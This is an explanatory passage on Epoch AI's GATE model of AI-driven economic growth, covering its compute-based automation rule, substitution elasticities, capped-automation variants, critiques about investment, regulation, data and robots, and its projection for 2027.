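Effective compute depends on the chips and the research. Better software improves every installed chip, while better hardware improves only new ones. Each year, 30% of the stock wears out or fails. Expanding the stock quickly is expensive because new chip factories take around two years to build. Under the paper's cost formula, expanding it by 10% in a year costs about a third more than the added chips' ordinary price, and doubling it costs ten times the ordinary price.

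The planner can use this compute to train more capable AI or to run the AI it already has. Training widens the range of tasks that AI can do. With β as the automated share, the rule is

$$\beta = \beta_0 + (1-\beta_0)\,\frac{\log C - \log C_{\text{start}}}{\log C_{\text{full}} - \log C_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $C$ is the effective compute behind the most capable system, $C_{\text{start}}$ is the level at which AI begins to take over new tasks, and $C_{\text{full}}$ is the level needed for all of them. By default these levels are about 4 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^36 operations. The starting share $\beta_0$ is 10%. (Jones and Tonetti's 81% is so much higher because it includes tasks done by tractors and machine tools, which GATE counts as ordinary capital.)

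Letting a system work longer on a problem can partly replace training. At most, using 100,000 times more computation per task has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10^25 operations, so even with this help, training must grow more than 200-fold before AI takes over any new tasks.

Running the AI creates "digital workers", which are perfect substitutes for people at the tasks AI can do. Each digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. The computing power available at the start, 10^28 operations a year, could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task or 10,000 on the hardest. A task that AI can do in principle may therefore remain too expensive to automate.

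GATE combines digital and human workers across tasks with the usual CES function, to give effective labour $E$. Output is then

$$Y = A\,E^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

where $K$ is ordinary capital and $A$ is fixed. The planner reinvests part of the extra output in chips and research, and the loop starts again. Since $A$ never rises, AI speeds up growth only by adding workers and the capital to go with them. It makes no discoveries outside computing, so GATE leaves out much of the feedback in Jones and Tonetti's model.

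The automation rule largely explains why GATE gives much faster growth. Every tenfold rise in effective compute automates another 15% of all tasks. If that rise takes a year, AI takes over 17% of the remaining tasks in the first year, ten times the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past. If effective compute grows steadily, AI takes over the same number of tasks each year, the schedule that produces a late surge. The paper uses this rule for simplicity and says the model could use any other. Modeling a long tail of ever harder tasks would require a different rule.

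### What happens when tasks are harder to substitute

Potlogea and Ho found that, with ρ at its default of −0.65 (σ of about 0.61), growth in GATE can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. In the model's production function, raising the automated share from 10% to 30% multiplies effective labour by 1.9 if digital workers are plentiful and people move freely to other tasks. Output then rises by 51% even if ordinary capital stays the same, which is 23% a year if the rise is spread over two years.

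GATE's default ρ is roughly the average of two values implied by published estimates of the capital–labour elasticity. Since those estimates are better read as upper bounds on σ, the true ρ is probably more negative. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of −2.3, and GATE lets users set ρ as low as −5.

Potlogea and Ho report that the timing of the acceleration depends on ρ, which sets the strength of bottlenecks, but that growth typically still accelerates massively within the first five simulated years even when bottlenecks are much stronger. This result counters the claim that bottlenecks would keep growth ordinary throughout automation, but it doesn't establish that a longer delay leads to a larger spurt.

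The next table gives the rise in effective labour at different stages, calculated from GATE's production function rather than taken from Epoch AI's simulations. The calculations assume that people move freely, that AI can run on 10^34 operations a year (a million times the starting amount), and that every automated task runs on the least computing power it can.

| ρ | σ | From 10% to 30% automated | From 10% to 85% automated | From 85% to full automation | Whole passage |
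|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 1.9-fold | 88-fold | 6.4-fold | 560-fold |
| −2.3 | 0.3 | 1.4-fold | 13-fold | 11-fold | 140-fold |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.4-fold | 8.6-fold | 11-fold | 98-fold |

If ordinary capital eventually grows in step, output rises by the same factors. When tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the gains come later and the last stage is larger, but the total gain is smaller. In the earlier example of a hundredfold gain, σ stopped mattering once machines did everything, because they were equally productive at every task. In GATE, the hardest tasks need vastly more computation than the easiest. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy has to use most of its compute on the hard ones, so the larger gain in the last stage makes up for only part of what the economy missed earlier.

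Potlogea and Ho's run with extra frictions comes closer to simulating a delay. In that run, workers never leave their original task, the planner sees only a tenth of the benefit of research, and investors believe there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. These frictions delay explosive growth until around full automation but don't prevent it. Because all three change at once, the run doesn't show how much of the delay comes from bottlenecks and how much from lower investment.

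### Stopping short of full automation

GATE and Davidson's model both assume that AI can eventually do every task. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* drops this assumption by putting a permanent cap on the share of tasks that AI can automate in Davidson's model. The model works as before until AI reaches the cap, and then automation stops.

| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output | Years with growth of 10% or more |
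|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 onwards |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

If people permanently keep some tasks, growth always falls back in the end to the pace of the slowest of those tasks. But an economy that permanently keeps a fifth of its tasks for people still has explosive growth for a time. To prevent it, automation would have to be capped at somewhere between 60% and 80% of tasks, a much lower share than most arguments about judges, therapists and nurses would suggest. The dates depend on Davidson's assumptions about computing, which are now three years old. The pattern of explosive growth followed by a slowdown is more robust, because it requires only rapid automation up to the cap and workers who can move to the remaining tasks.

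A second exercise still allows full automation but makes some tasks much harder to automate, as physical work might be. The cells show the number of years from when growth first reaches double digits to full automation, with peak growth in brackets.

| Share of tasks that are extra hard | 1,000 times more compute | A million times more | A billion times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years (59%) | 9 years (59%) | 15 years (60%) |
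| 30% | 8 years (56%) | 12 years (35%) | 24 years (35%) |
| 50% | 9 years (75%) | 16 years (45%) | 41 years (37%) |

Without any extra-hard tasks, the wait is five years and peak growth is 109%. This peak isn't comparable with those in the first exercise, which used a different baseline. The wait grows much less than the computing requirement, because fast growth pays for more computing. Raising the requirement a billionfold for a tenth of tasks adds only ten years to the wait.

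But here, despite the longer wait, peak growth is lower with the hard tasks than without them in every case. In some runs, growth peaks before full automation, especially when the remaining tasks are few but very hard. By the time AI can do those tasks, the economy has already had most of its gains from automating the others. In the earlier examples, growth surged because the last tasks were automated as quickly as the first. If the last few take 15 years, their gains are spread over that time.

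### Investors, rules, data and robots

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode recorded soon after GATE's launch, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried to make the model produce slow growth. With the most pessimistic settings it allows, world growth still reached 10% in 2030. They thought a useful model should allow for growth not taking off. They also changed the FLOP gap, expressed as a share of the distance between the largest existing training run and full automation, from 55% to 40%. The large rise in output then came in 2028 instead of 2027, which bothered Fradkin because nobody has a good estimate of the gap.

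Some of GATE's optimistic results come from its assumption that a planner decides how much to invest in AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, acknowledges that the default run immediately devotes a fifth of world output to AI. The planner invests this much because it is certain that automation will succeed and counts every future benefit. Real investors don't know how much AI will be able to do or how much of the profit they will keep. When Potlogea and Ho add both problems to the model, AI's initial share of world output falls from 24% to around 15%, still far more than the world actually invests. Rival companies also duplicate one another's training runs. Benzell suggested dividing the training compute by five to allow for this, though he suspected it might delay automation by only a year.

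The single value of ρ is harder to defend. It implies that trimming hedges substitutes for driving a bus as well as it does for any other work, and Benzell said he wouldn't know how to begin estimating such a number. It also stays the same as AI improves. An AI assistant that drafts documents can make an experienced lawyer more valuable, while a later system might manage the case and need her only for a signature. The paper acknowledges that these relationships are probably more complex and change over time. GATE overstates growth midway through automation if tasks become harder to replace as fewer remain, but may understate it if firms learn to redesign their work around what AI does well.

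GATE has no regulation by default either. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that by leaving out legal and social frictions, the model misses what we would most want to know about a future without a rapid takeoff. The capped version of Davidson's model partly fills this gap, since a rule that reserves tasks for people works like a cap. But that version can't represent a rule that slows adoption everywhere, such as lengthy safety approval for each new use. GATE also has no ordinary delay between when AI can do a task and when firms let it, apart from the cost of running the AI.

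A lack of training data may limit AI before a lack of computing power does. The paper leaves data out and acknowledges that this could make automation look too quick, especially for work that requires physical experience. A robot can't learn to rewire old houses from text, and recordings of electricians at work are expensive to collect. AI could generate its own training data, but *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* points out that each artificial example has to represent the real world accurately, and that the examples together have to occur in realistic proportions. Simulated houses that never had a badly placed pipe, for example, would be poor training for a robot electrician.

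Even with enough data, automating physical work requires building robots. GATE leaves this out by assuming that software alone can replace any worker, which Epoch AI concedes is unrealistic. This is probably the largest omission for the final stage of automation, because the remaining tasks are likely to be physical. The paper also cites a 2024 estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Full automation requires a run of at least 10^34 effective operations. If software reaches the paper's assumed limit, that would take about 10^30 actual operations or slightly fewer, which is within the range where these delays could become a problem.

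Other omissions make GATE's growth forecasts too low. AI in the model never improves medicine, materials or farming methods, though such research could raise growth well above what additional workers provide. The model also rules out the software explosion that some AI researchers expect, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without much economic growth. These omissions don't offset the omission of robots and rules, because faster research would mostly raise growth after automation is under way, while a lack of robots could delay automation of the last tasks by many years.

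### The projection for 2027

In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, nearly eight times the average of about 3% that Epoch AI gives for recent history. Potlogea and Ho called that growth rate extremely unlikely when they published the result, and Benzell and Fradkin put the odds at about one in a thousand. According to Epoch AI's guide to GATE, the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts.

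The model's account of investment was the first part to fail. In the model, spending on AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres. Growth near 3% in 2027 would therefore confirm that the world didn't follow the planner's programme, but it would be little evidence of how fast the economy would have grown if it had.

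It also would not show that automation is decades away. At GATE's starting rates of progress, hardware and software improvements make up for a fiftyfold shortfall in spending in about five years. The shortfall in chips is smaller than the shortfall in spending, because the planner pays very high prices to expand so fast. However, lower research spending would also slow the improvements. An error of this kind could make the model's dates several years too early without changing its later path much.

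A more informative test would come once AI can do perhaps 30% of labour tasks at low cost. If growth were still ordinary several years later, GATE's default account of production would look doubtful, but growth could still surge later. With σ at 0.3 and workers who can't change tasks, going from 10% to 30% automated raises output by only about 7% before firms add more capital, compared with 51% under the default assumptions. Spread over a decade, the 7% gain would add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, which would be easy to miss among recessions and recoveries.
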